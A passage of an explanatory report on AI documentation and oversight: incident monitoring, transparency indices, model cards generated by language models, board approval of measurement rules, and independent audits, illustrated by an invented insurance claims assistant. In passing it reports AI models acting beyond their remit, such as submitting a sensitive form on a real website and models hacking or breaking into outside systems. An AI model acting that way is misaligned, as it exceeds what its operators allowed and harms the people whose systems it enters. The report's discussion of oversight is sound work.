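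As with limitations, a public version can omit details if the developer explains why. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less severe cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

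### User privacy

To check whether the assistant reversed a denial, a person or a program has to read the claim, which may contain a medical history. Removing the claimant's name may not be enough to keep them anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of activity in an incident report could identify a user. A public report of "a dog bite in a small town in August" could also identify the claimant.

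The claims developer can reduce the risk by running the detector on the insurer's own computers and receiving only the version number, the type of error and the number of flags. The insurer's handlers, who may already read the papers, could check the random sample. Only confirmed errors would need to leave the insurer, with identifying details removed.

Deciding how long to keep the sessions is harder. Deleting them quickly protects privacy, but Anthropic could find a January incident in August only because it still had the transcripts. If the claims developer deleted every session after 30 days, it could never apply a better detector to the previous quarter's sessions. The insurer already has to keep the claim papers, so it could store the summaries with them and rerun the detector when the developer improves it. The contract would have to require this, since an insurer would otherwise have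 little reason to spend money looking for its own past mistakes.

### The penalty for looking hard

A developer that looks hard for failures will find more of them and may seem worse than a careless competitor. Suppose two claims assistants each make the same error in 835 of 1,000,000 sessions. One developer monitors every session, detects 60% of the errors, and confirms about 500. The other monitors a random 10% of sessions, detects 30% of the errors in those, and confirms about 25. An insurer comparing only the confirmed errors would think the second product was twenty times safer.

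Anthropic's experience suggests the worry is reasonable. Its disclosures brought alarming headlines and demands from Congress, and Mowshowitz pointed out that the company had noticed the break-ins only in a review prompted by events at OpenAI. But he was also grateful for the risk report. Assuming Anthropic hadn't left out the worst, he came away with a moderately more positive view, because he would have expected mistakes at least as bad and hadn't expected the company to disclose them all. A busy insurance buyer may be less forgiving than Mowshowitz, who read 186 pages.

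Publishing coverage and sensitivity removes part of the penalty. Dividing each count by the share of sessions monitored and by the sensitivity gives about 830 errors for both products. The estimate for the careless developer would be much less certain, because it depends on only 25 cases. The insurer could prefer the other product for that reason.

This works only if both developers publish those figures and define the error in the same way. A developer that barely checks for errors has no reason to volunteer how much it checks, so insurers would have to require that information from every bidder. Insurers could also run the same set of claims through each product and have their own handlers count the errors, so the counts wouldn't depend on how thoroughly each developer had checked.

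## How complete published documentation is

Much of what a developer should record, such as the sources of its training data or the share of sessions it monitors, is never published. Some researchers measure how much is published by putting a fixed list of questions to a few large companies, and others by running programs over thousands of model cards. Nearly all of them check whether a developer disclosed something but not whether it was true.

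### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the best-known list, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the latest scores are for the companies' flagship models of May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3.

Thirty-four of the indicators cover what went into the model (data, labour and computing power), 30 cover the model itself and 36 cover its use after release. The team asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven did. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the team searched public material. Two researchers scored each answer separately, agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then had a week to respond, and this stage raised the average score by almost 10 points.

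| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| Average of all companies in that edition | 37 | 58 | 41 |

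Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, scoring an average of 15%. They also scored poorly on how much people use the model (25%), computing power (26%) and the model's impact (29%). They did best on protections for the products built on the model (75%), and on release practices and acceptable-use policies (69% each). IBM got all 34 points for disclosing what went into its models, while Midjourney and Mistral got none.

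Twelve companies published results on capabilities, but none reported how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. Although an insurer comparing base models for a claims assistant could read every supplier's list of forbidden uses, it couldn't tell whether a high test score came from memorised questions. Only four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and only three published evidence that their safeguards worked.

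The fall in the average from 58 to 41 is weaker evidence of a decline in transparency than it appears, although Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states that transparency declined in 2025. Much of the fall comes from a change in the companies covered. Among the nine that appear in both editions, the average fell only from about 55 to 49. Wan and colleagues also made the questions harder, writing 55 new indicators and keeping only nine unchanged. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in general terms, but now has to list the ones it specifically trained for.

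Some companies, though, disclosed less than they had before. OpenAI named its provider of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped stating the size of its training data and the energy it used. Meta described Llama 2's prohibited behaviours but not Llama 4's, and it published no technical report for Llama 4.

The scores also depend on who filled in the report. Companies that reported on themselves averaged about 54, and the others averaged 25. Secretive companies may be less willing to take part, but a company can also disclose facts in its report that no search would have found. Searches also miss some published facts. When the team gave the same search to an AI agent, it found relevant information that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on 8.

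### Studies of many model cards

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed 100 model cards from Hugging Face. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, test metrics and computing requirements. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often with little detail, and about 60% mentioned out-of-scope uses. These cards and the documentation of five leading models used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information. A program that looks for a section called "Limitations" could easily miss the same information under another heading.

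They also built a pipeline that searches the web for a model's documentation and has three language models vote on whether each item is detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. Safety evaluations and critical risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, make up 45% of the score. The largest gap was in documentation of deceptive behaviour, where the 50 models lost 148 of 200 possible points (4 per model). They lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations (invented statements) and 116 of 200 on child safety.

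In this study, xAI scored about 80%, although it got 14 out of 100 in the Index. The two scores are hard to compare because the Index scored Grok 3, whereas Mamirov and colleagues examined the documentation of Grok 4.1, which covers refusals and dangerous uses in detail. The Index also covers many things the Atlas leaves out, such as payments for licensed data and the number of users. Microsoft also scored about 80%, despite the D and F that the AI Accountability Lab gave its document on Phi-4's training data. Readers therefore need to see the questions behind a transparency score to interpret it.

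The largest early study, Liang and colleagues' 2024 analysis of 32,111 Hugging Face model cards, found that sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete, according to *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). *AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 2 million models that found documentation getting worse as developers relied more on templates and automatic generation. In *AdaQE-CG*'s own data, cards for text-generation models, by far the most common kind, tended to be less complete than others.

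Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, compared 1,576,152 Hugging Face cards with the templates in NIST's September 2025 outline, the forerunner of its draft standard. Another 753,881 models, about a third of the total, had no card. The list of the most frequent words in the cards begins with "information" and "needed", probably because Hugging Face's blank template has "More Information Needed" wherever the developer hasn't written anything.

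Only 35% of 92 ordinary model cards matched NIST's template for models, compared with 54% of 39 cards for very popular models. The test was lenient, since a card passed if at least one of its headings roughly matched one of NIST's.

### Documentation and downloads

Bajcsy and Keyrouz also ranked cards by how many words they shared with NIST's templates and compared this with the models' ranking by downloads. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings agreed perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated. The correlation was 0.31 for 16 cards from across the platform, 0.33 for the sample of ordinary models, and −0.04 for the most popular ones. In their abstract they also mention correlations with likes, but these results all use downloads. Zhang and colleagues studied 123,013 models with published papers and found that a card's completeness had a correlation of 0.41 with the model's likes and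 0.29 with its downloads.

These figures don't show that documentation causes reuse. With only 16 cards, a correlation of 0.31 could easily be chance. Counting shared words also favours long cards, and even a blank template contains words like "training", "evaluation" and "limitations". The counts are probably faulty too, because the paper lists "available", "base" and "benchmarks" among words that never occur in any of the nearly 1.6 million cards.

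The main problem is that a well-funded team is likely to produce both a good model and a good card, and a larger sample wouldn't solve this. In the *AdaQE-CG* data, completeness correlated almost as strongly with the use of PyTorch, a popular programming framework (0.39), and with one common open-source licence (0.37) as with likes. Both look like signs of an organised project. Popularity may also improve the card, since a model with many users attracts questions and people willing to answer them. A download also doesn't show that anyone read the card, or even that a person rather than a program requested the file.

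Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and found a moderate association with increased weekly downloads. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of existing cards, because the new cards came before the increase. But 42 models is a small sample, and the result doesn't show whether people chose more suitable models or used them more safely, which matters more than downloads.

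### Cards written by language models

Since many developers won't write model cards, researchers have tried having language models write them. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the files and papers for 48 models, but not their existing cards. Gemini had to write a new card for each model and cite a source for every statement.

A jury of language models found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards (54%). The other 22 had errors in an average of 1.4 sections each. That is about 2% of all sections, but each card has 34 sections, so almost half the cards had at least one error.

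In about 60% of the errors, the card misreported its source, for example by giving the wrong size for a dataset. In about 23%, the information was invented. For example, Gemini inferred from the name of one version of Llama 2 that the model specialised in a particular language. In the remaining 17%, the jury couldn't verify the cited source, sometimes because the researchers had removed or shortened the file. Some errors came from the developers' own documents. The paper on the speech model Whisper gives 80 channels for its audio input, but the configuration file for the version in the study gives 128.

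The true error rate could be quite different. Gemini was both the writer and one of the jurors, and the researchers didn't check by hand whether the sections the jury flagged were wrong. The 48 models were also among the best documented on Hugging Face. For a typical model, the writer would have less documentation to work from and more gaps to fill.

In a second test, Toma and colleagues asked an earlier version of Gemini to move the text of the 48 original cards into a standard template without adding anything. Human checkers found that the model still added or distorted something in about 10% of sections. Problems were most common in the sections on intended users and ethical considerations, affecting 15 cards each. In the card for DeepSeek-V2-Chat, Gemini inserted broad claims about safety practices that the original didn't contain. Such claims are hard to spot because they would sound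 plausible in almost any card.

When the sources don't mention something, the system in *AdaQE-CG* is designed to write an entry based on cards for similar models. The design allows this for properties that similar models often share, such as intended uses and limitations, but not for unique facts such as who developed the model. Yet in the paper's own example, the system supplied an MIT licence this way. The licence may be correct, but another model's licence is not evidence that it is.

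Borrowing another product's limitations is worse. If the developer of the fictional claims assistant used this system, the assistant's card might list the failures of a competitor's product but not mention that the assistant tends to leave out exclusion clauses. The card would look more complete than one with the limitations left blank, so an insurer would have less reason to ask about them.

Language models may also be poor judges of these cards. In *AdaQE-CG*, two groups of human raters preferred the human-written model cards to the generated ones, with average scores out of 5 of 3.98 against 3.74 in one group and 3.50 against 3.32 in the other. Both language-model judges slightly preferred the generated cards. This is a reason for caution about the Atlas scores and the 54% figure, which both depend on such judges.

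### False statements can earn full marks

Completeness is the share of the expected information that a document contains, and accuracy is whether that information is true. A document can do well on one and poorly on the other even when nobody is trying to mislead. In *MetaGAI*, ten language models wrote cards from research papers. Gemma 3 27B filled in 73% of the model-card fields that the reference cards contained, and other language models rated the quality of its entries at 3.9 out of 5. GPT-5-Mini filled in only 22% but scored 4.3. The model with the highest quality score left out 21% of the fields.

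The Index awards points for disclosure, so a false answer can earn as much as a true one if it is specific and plausible. For example, IBM got the point for reporting that its model cost $10 million, and Writer got it for reporting $7 million to $8 million. There is no particular reason to doubt either company, but Wan and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would find such costs very hard to estimate.

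A company can earn some points by explaining that it lacks the information and naming whoever has it, such as the cloud provider that knows how much energy the training used. Rewarding this makes sense because the reader learns whom to ask, but it means IBM's score of 95 doesn't guarantee that the company disclosed 95 pieces of information.

Suppose the claims developer measures an omission rate of 3.1% but misplaces the decimal point and publishes 0.31%. If the entry also gives the sample, date and version, it would probably get full marks for completeness, and correcting the number wouldn't raise the score. A competitor that writes "We haven't measured this" would probably get no marks, although its statement is true and more useful than the wrong number.

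The indicators that come closest to measuring accuracy record whether a company has published the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat its tests. Only AI21 Labs and IBM had done so for capabilities, only IBM for risks, and no company for safeguards. Outsiders can't test facts about training data or internal monitoring this way, so a reviewer needs access to the evidence file to check them.

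### Incentives and the effect of scores

Good test results help companies sell a model, but disclosing its risks may help someone sue them. Disclosing training data can also attract copyright suits, and details of computing power can help competitors. Google told the Index team that exact figures on computing power, combined with other details, could reveal its methods. Anthropic withheld information on 27 indicators and gave the same one-sentence reason each time, citing the protection of competitive advantages and intellectual property.

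Buyers can give companies a reason to publish more documentation. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 in the Index, more than twice the average of those that also serve consumers. A business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks and has staff who can read the documentation. But one company declined to take part because it thought this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that focus on business customers.

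Wan and colleagues argue that a company's own choices affect disclosure more than industry-wide pressures do, because IBM got every point for disclosing what went into its model and others got none. This is partly right, but those choices may reflect how much each company had to lose by disclosing. IBM probably had fewer secrets worth protecting in its $10 million model than the companies with the most expensive models had, and the companies thought to use the most computing power disclosed the least about it.

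When the first Index came out, co-author Rishi Bommasani hoped the rankings would motivate companies to "improve their transparency", according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. There is some evidence that they did. In the 2024 edition, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their models from theft, some of them for the first time in response to the Index.

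However, the number of companies willing to report on themselves fell from 14 to 7 between those editions. All six companies that appear in every edition scored lower in 2025 than in 2024. The five companies in the Index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but gain little from reaching the top.

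Transparency scores seem to influence mainly companies that already want to look transparent, and those companies may tailor their disclosures to the scoring criteria. Almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of the examples that the Index team had sent out, which also made them easier to compare. The threat of fines seems to influence more companies. The number of EU training-data summaries rose once enforcement began, but most of those summaries were too vague to use.

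## Board approval of the methodology

A developer that counts its own incidents can improve its record by changing what it counts. To prevent this, it needs a written methodology that sets out what it measures, how it counts, what it must report and how these rules may change. Somebody with authority over the people who do the counting should approve the methodology before the results come in. In a company, the approver is usually a committee of the board of directors.

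Approving a result is different from approving the rules for measuring it. Suppose the claims developer's staff tell the committee that the assistant caused 22 incidents last quarter, down from 40 (all figures about the assistant are invented). To approve that result, the directors would have to judge whether 22 is correct, which they can't do without reading the claims, and they would already know that they prefer 22 to 40. To approve the rules, they would decide whether, for example, an error counts if the handler noticed it before paying. A director can decide that without technical training, and before anyone knows how many such errors there will be.

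Advance approval has limits because staff can misapply a good rule, and directors can often guess whether a rule will raise or lower the incident count, since a narrower definition never increases the count. The committee still needs someone to check how staff applied the rules. It should also see each result before publication, but have no power to change it.

### What the methodology should fix

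| What to fix | Possible rule for the claims assistant |
|---|---|
| Definitions | An incident is a wrong summary that an insurer or policyholder reports and two claims handlers confirm |
| Sampling | Each quarter, handlers read 300 flagged sessions and 3,000 unflagged ones, which a program picks at random |
| Thresholds | The developer delays a release if the measured omission rate is above 5% |
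| Error tolerance | The 95% interval for a published rate is at most 2.5 percentage points wide |
| Exceptions | The committee can grant one for up to 30 days, and the developer publishes the reason |
| Sign-off | The head of monitoring signs the figures, and an internal checker signs that they follow the rules |
| Changes | The developer announces a change before the quarter starts and restates the previous quarter's figure |

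The wording of the limit affects which versions pass. Version 5 is over the 5% limit because the rule refers to the measured omission rate, which is 5.9%. An engineer could not defend the release by arguing that the interval starts at about 4.9%, so the true rate might be below 5%. A stricter rule would require the whole interval to be below 5%, which would also discourage small tests. A team that found 6 omissions in 200 claims would measure only 3%, but its interval would reach about 6.4%, so it would fail the stricter rule.

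Exceptions need an end date so that they don't become normal practice. The developer might have a good reason to keep version 5 running for two weeks while it repairs the instructions. If the developer asks for a third extension, the committee should probably conclude that it wants a higher limit and require it to argue for one openly.

The work needs at least four parties. The monitoring team, as preparer, drafts the methodology, counts the incidents and writes the documentation. An internal checker recounts a sample and confirms that the team followed the rules. The checker shouldn't report to the executive responsible for selling the assistant. The board committee approves the methodology and any exceptions. An outside reviewer then tests the figures against the evidence file, and should report directly to the committee as well as to management. Neither the checker nor the reviewer should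 draft rules that they will test. A developer with fifteen employees may not have anyone to spare as checker, but it could hire an experienced claims handler for a few days each quarter.

### Restating an earlier figure

In the first of the two quarters, the claims developer counted every reported error that was confirmed, and got 40. It then redefined an incident as an error that led an insurer to pay the wrong amount. In the second quarter it counted 22, and reported that incidents had fallen by 45%.

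Only 24 of the original 40 errors had led to a wrong payment, so under the new definition incidents fell by 8%, from 24 to 22. The change in definition accounts for 16 of the apparent drop of 18.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline (old definition, then new) | 40 | 22 | −45% |
| New definition in both quarters | 24 | 22 | −8% |
| Old definition in both quarters | 40 | 43 | +7.5% |

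Reported errors rose slightly, but the last row shows that handlers caught 21 of them before paying, compared with 16 the quarter before. The restated figure doesn't show this. An insurer might conclude that the assistant hadn't improved and that its staff had become more careful.

The restatement also weakens the evidence that incidents became less frequent. If the true rate of incidents had stayed the same, a fall at least as large as 24 to 22 would happen by chance about 44% of the time. A fall at least as large as 40 to 22 would happen less than 2% of the time, so the headline would look like convincing evidence of progress.

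The new definition is defensible, since wrong payments are what hurt people. The methodology should allow such changes but require the developer to apply the new definition to the previous period, publish both figures with the reason for the change, and continue the old count for perhaps a year.

Restating the earlier figure depends on old records. Suppose that 20 of the 40 errors clearly led to a wrong payment, 12 clearly didn't, and the log is too vague to classify the other 8. The restated figure is between 20 and 28, so the change is between a 10% rise and a 21% fall. The developer should publish that range and not announce a fall. The person sorting the cases shouldn't know which quarter each came from, because someone hoping for a fall may be more likely to see wrong payments in the earlier quarter.

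Thresholds can change in the same way. Anthropic lists two revised risk thresholds near the front of its August 2026 risk report, one for automating AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. The first revision clarified that a model doesn't cross the threshold if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Listing the changes beside the results is good practice. To do the equivalent of restating a figure, a developer would assess the same models against the old and new wording and report whether the conclusion differs.

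### What US bank supervisors asked for

Banks have the most developed precedent. The Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the OCC (the regulator of national banks) set out how a bank should control its models in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7. They used "model" differently from AI developers, to mean any method that turns data into quantitative estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default.

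Documentation had to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked, its limitations and its key assumptions. The regulators recognised that people who know a model well may not see the point of documenting it, and told banks to give those people incentives to do so. Each bank also had to keep an inventory of its models that included any exceptions to its policies.

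The guidance is best known for the idea of "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. These people need incentives, competence and influence. The regulators wanted to judge independence more by what the challengers did than by whom they reported to, and suggested looking for cases where a bank had changed a model because of a challenge. The claims developer could apply the same test to its internal checker. If the checker hasn't changed a figure in three years, people are probably ignoring the checker, though the monitoring team may be excellent.

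The regulators also warned that people who use a model are less likely to question a result that benefits them. The claims developer's sales department, for example, is unlikely to question a 45% fall. The regulators also expected a bank that adjusted a model to compare the forecasts of both the old and new versions with what actually happened, and the same logic applies to counting incidents under both definitions.

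Under the 2011 guidance, the board or its delegates approved the bank's policies on model risk and reviewed them every year. Those policies were to promote accuracy targets, standards for acceptable discrepancies, and procedures for responding to unacceptable ones. Senior management carried out the policies and reported regularly to the board. Risk-control staff could temporarily waive the usual checks on a model, with safeguards such as deadlines and limits on its use. Internal auditors assessed the whole arrangement, but any who had helped validate models could not take part.

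In April 2026, the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced all this with the shorter SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It keeps effective challenge and still requires challengers to have expertise, sufficient independence and standing. But as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) points out, it replaces specific duties, such as the annual approval of policies, with a general remark that clear roles and accountability are beneficial. It also drops the annual review of every model. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

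SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI, in a footnote, as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to rely on their general risk management for those systems. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin announcing the change, says that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of such AI. A bank that used something like the claims assistant would find no specific help in the guidance. The 2011 guidance probably wouldn't have helped much either, because it covered only methods with quantitative output, and a summary is text.

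The precedent shows that large companies can work this way, but it is weak evidence that board approval improves accuracy. The 2011 guidance drew on the experience of supervisors and banks, and didn't cite a comparison of banks with and without board approval. The regulators dropped the annual approval after fifteen years, which counts slightly against it, but they said the revision was meant to fit practices to each bank's risks and didn't claim that boards had failed.

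### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Five months later, the US government persuaded AI companies to promise something similar. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of six companies: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and xAI's Elon Musk. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI.

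*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls that six AI companies accepted. In the first, a company monitors its frontier models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensures that the models don't break into other systems. In the second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems. In the third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. In the fourth, an independent board committee oversees the work, receives reports from the people running the controls, the internal team and the external auditor or evaluator, and ensures that the company fixes any problems found.

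These layers correspond closely to the preparer, internal checker, outside reviewer and board committee, but the accord leaves out the methodology. According to the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the internal team and the external auditor both assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what it intends, and none of the four layers requires anyone to approve that decision first. If the claims developer signed up and intended its detector to catch 20% of reversed denials, a detector that caught 20% would pass.

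The layers also don't define "issue" or "independent", set an acceptable level of error, specify how often the auditor must look, or require anyone to publish the findings. Some of this may come later, since the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", which seems about right.

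### What developers' boards approve

Of the large developers' frameworks, Anthropic's comes closest to board approval of the rules. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. This process is from version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July and was still the latest version listed by Anthropic (2026) on December 2.

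The board has less say over individual risk reports than over the methodology. The same two executives give final approval to each report and any resulting plans to develop or release models, then promptly inform the board and the trust. Both bodies must explicitly approve a report only if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already poses similar risks. This exception is sensible because a company competing with others will find that argument especially tempting.

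The Responsible Scaling Officer has a lot of power under this arrangement, because the officer proposes the rules, interprets them, approves decisions made under them and receives reports of violations. To offset this, Anthropic lets staff report a violation to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and if the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. An outside firm also reviews about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures.

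OpenAI's board has more power over individual releases than Anthropic's policy gives its board in ordinary cases. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit that the committee can also delay a major release until the company has resolved safety concerns.

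In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach, but by August the company was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A new version would be a good opportunity to state whether the committee must also approve changes to the thresholds.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had internal bodies, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, approve the response when a model reached a warning threshold. It gave no role to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google has since revised the framework. To keep the promise that Pichai signed in September, Google needs a board committee with this job.

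Companies could disclose such arrangements in their annual reports. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a July draft from a non-profit that works with AI companies and civil society groups, suggests what to include. The draft is meant to help companies apply existing reporting standards to AI. Its four parts are governance, strategy, the management of risks and impacts, and metrics. The governance part covers whether the board has relevant expertise, what information it receives, what triggers its attention, and whether directors sign off the results of risk assessments and audits.

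These are useful questions, but the sign-off concerns results, and the draft has no question about who approved the definitions behind a company's metrics. It lists consistency and comparability among the principles of good reporting, but has no rule for restating a figure after a definition changes. IFRS S1, one of the investor-reporting standards the draft builds on, normally requires a company that redefines a metric to give a revised figure for the earlier period. Partnership on AI could adopt the same rule for incident counts and test results.

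### Expertise, information and commercial interest

Directors may not know enough to judge the methodology they are asked to approve. A retired insurance executive can decide whether a near miss should count, but may not notice that the detector's sensitivity was measured on errors that are unusually easy to spot. The committee could hire its own technical adviser or include a director with the right background. If it does neither, it will probably approve whatever the staff propose.

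Frequent changes to evaluations are a harder problem for board approval. In 2024, Anthropic gave up the idea of having its board approve evaluations in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often for this to be practical. Anthropic (2026) also records that, earlier that year, it replaced the tasks in one evaluation, although its policy could be read as requiring a policy update first. The company believed the new tasks gave a stronger assessment, and it may well have been right, but a developer would give the same explanation for a change that merely suited it.

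A board that meets every quarter can approve the requirements that any test must meet, such as a minimum number of cases, a measured error rate for the grader and a pass mark chosen before the first run. Staff can then choose the tests, since the board meets too rarely to approve tests that change every month. For urgent changes, the committee's chair could decide within a day or two and report to the full committee afterwards.

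Directors also depend on management for information. Basu writes that, on the day of the White House signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If executives dismiss a warning, the board may never hear about it. It helps a little if the methodology lists in advance what management must send each quarter, because directors can then notice that something is missing, even if they couldn't have known to ask for it.

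Direct reporting probably helps more. Anthropic's board gets quarterly updates on reported violations of the policy, including those the company couldn't substantiate. At least 200 employees also see each unredacted risk report, so many informed people could notice if it misled the directors. However, outside reviewers may receive a report up to a week after the board does and then have 30 days to comment, so the board may consider it without their views. Anthropic hopes to reverse that order.

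The hardest problem is the directors' commercial interest. Directors usually answer to shareholders and often own shares, and lower incident counts help sales. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns on OpenAI's structure, when California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to become a public benefit corporation, their attorneys general required its directors to consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, not stockholders' financial interests. This removes one legal excuse for putting profit first, but it does less about a director who sincerely believes that the mission depends on staying ahead of competitors.

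The claims developer has no such agreement, and an insurer can't check its directors' motives. But with very little trust in the board, the insurer can still use a methodology published before the quarter began, a list of exceptions with reasons, and the figures 40, 24 and 22 shown together. If the developer publishes only that its board has approved the methodology, the insurer can't tell whether the fall was 8% or 45%.

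## How an independent reviewer checks the documentation

An outside reviewer, unlike the insurer, can read the evidence file and find out whether incidents fell by 8% or 45%. Six of the largest AI companies signed the White House accord and agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there is also no agreed standard for a rigorous audit of an AI company. However, accountants worked out most of the steps of a review long ago, and these suit the claims assistant well (all figures about its review are invented).

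### Claims, criteria and access

The reviewer and developer first agree in writing on which statements the reviewer will check and what would make each one correct. The reviewer can check the statement "Version 4 omitted an exclusion in 3.1% of typed English claims" if the methodology defines an omission, but can't check "The assistant is reliable" until somebody defines "reliable".

ISAE 3000 is the international standard for assurance on anything other than past financial statements. National bodies also issue it, as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants did in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022). Accountants who follow it may accept a job only if the criteria they will judge by are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. For example, a rule that counted only the omissions insurers complained about would not be complete.

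The developer shouldn't choose alone which statements the reviewer checks, since it would pick those with the best evidence. The reviewer also needs the right to widen the review when something looks wrong. Under the White House timetable, companies must hire their auditors a month before their minimum internal standards for safety controls are due. An auditor could use that month to object to weak standards, unless the contract has already fixed what the auditor may examine.

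Next, the reviewer needs access to the evidence file, the old versions of the assistant, the incident log and the staff. The claim papers contain medical histories, so the reviewer should read them at the insurer's office or on the developer's computers.

Access is often the hardest part to negotiate. In November, OpenAI began letting outsiders work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks, its staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also read selected internal evaluations, many transcripts and documents that argue for the models' safety. They can ask for more access, but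 OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models.

The best of these terms is that Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected the conclusions. Without that, readers couldn't tell whether a reviewer had found no problems or had been unable to look. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right that Apollo negotiated for its own pilot, in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI. That right may already matter, because EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, by Apollo's account, OpenAI narrowed the pilot, so Apollo may be unable to determine whether the models can act against users.

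### Tracing claims and searching records

To test accuracy, the reviewer starts from a published statement and works back to the records. For the 3.1% rate, the reviewer finds the log of the September test, counts the omissions, confirms that the test used version 4, and checks that two handlers compared each summary with the claim papers. If the log shows 62 omissions in 2,000 claims and everything else matches, the statement is accurate.

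The reviewer could do this for every statement on the public page, find no errors, and still miss a bad result that the developer never mentioned. To test completeness, the reviewer has to start from the company's records and check whether each important fact in them appears in the documentation.

The evidence file is a poor place to start this search, because the developer compiled it to support what it published. Records that the company keeps for other reasons, such as bills for computing power, customer complaints and timesheets, are better. A handler takes about ten minutes to compare a summary with its papers, so the September test should have taken two handlers about 667 hours in total. The timesheets show 1,000 hours. The extra 333 hours would be enough for both handlers to check another 1,000 claims. When the reviewer asks about those hours, the developer hands over the results of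 a test of version 4 on 1,000 handwritten claims, which show that the assistant omitted an exclusion in 140 of them.

The published entry falsely says that the developer did not test handwritten claims. Tracing the statement to a record couldn't have exposed the error, because a test that was never run would leave no record. Even a thorough search can't prove that nothing is missing, so the reviewer should list the records searched.

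### How many records to read

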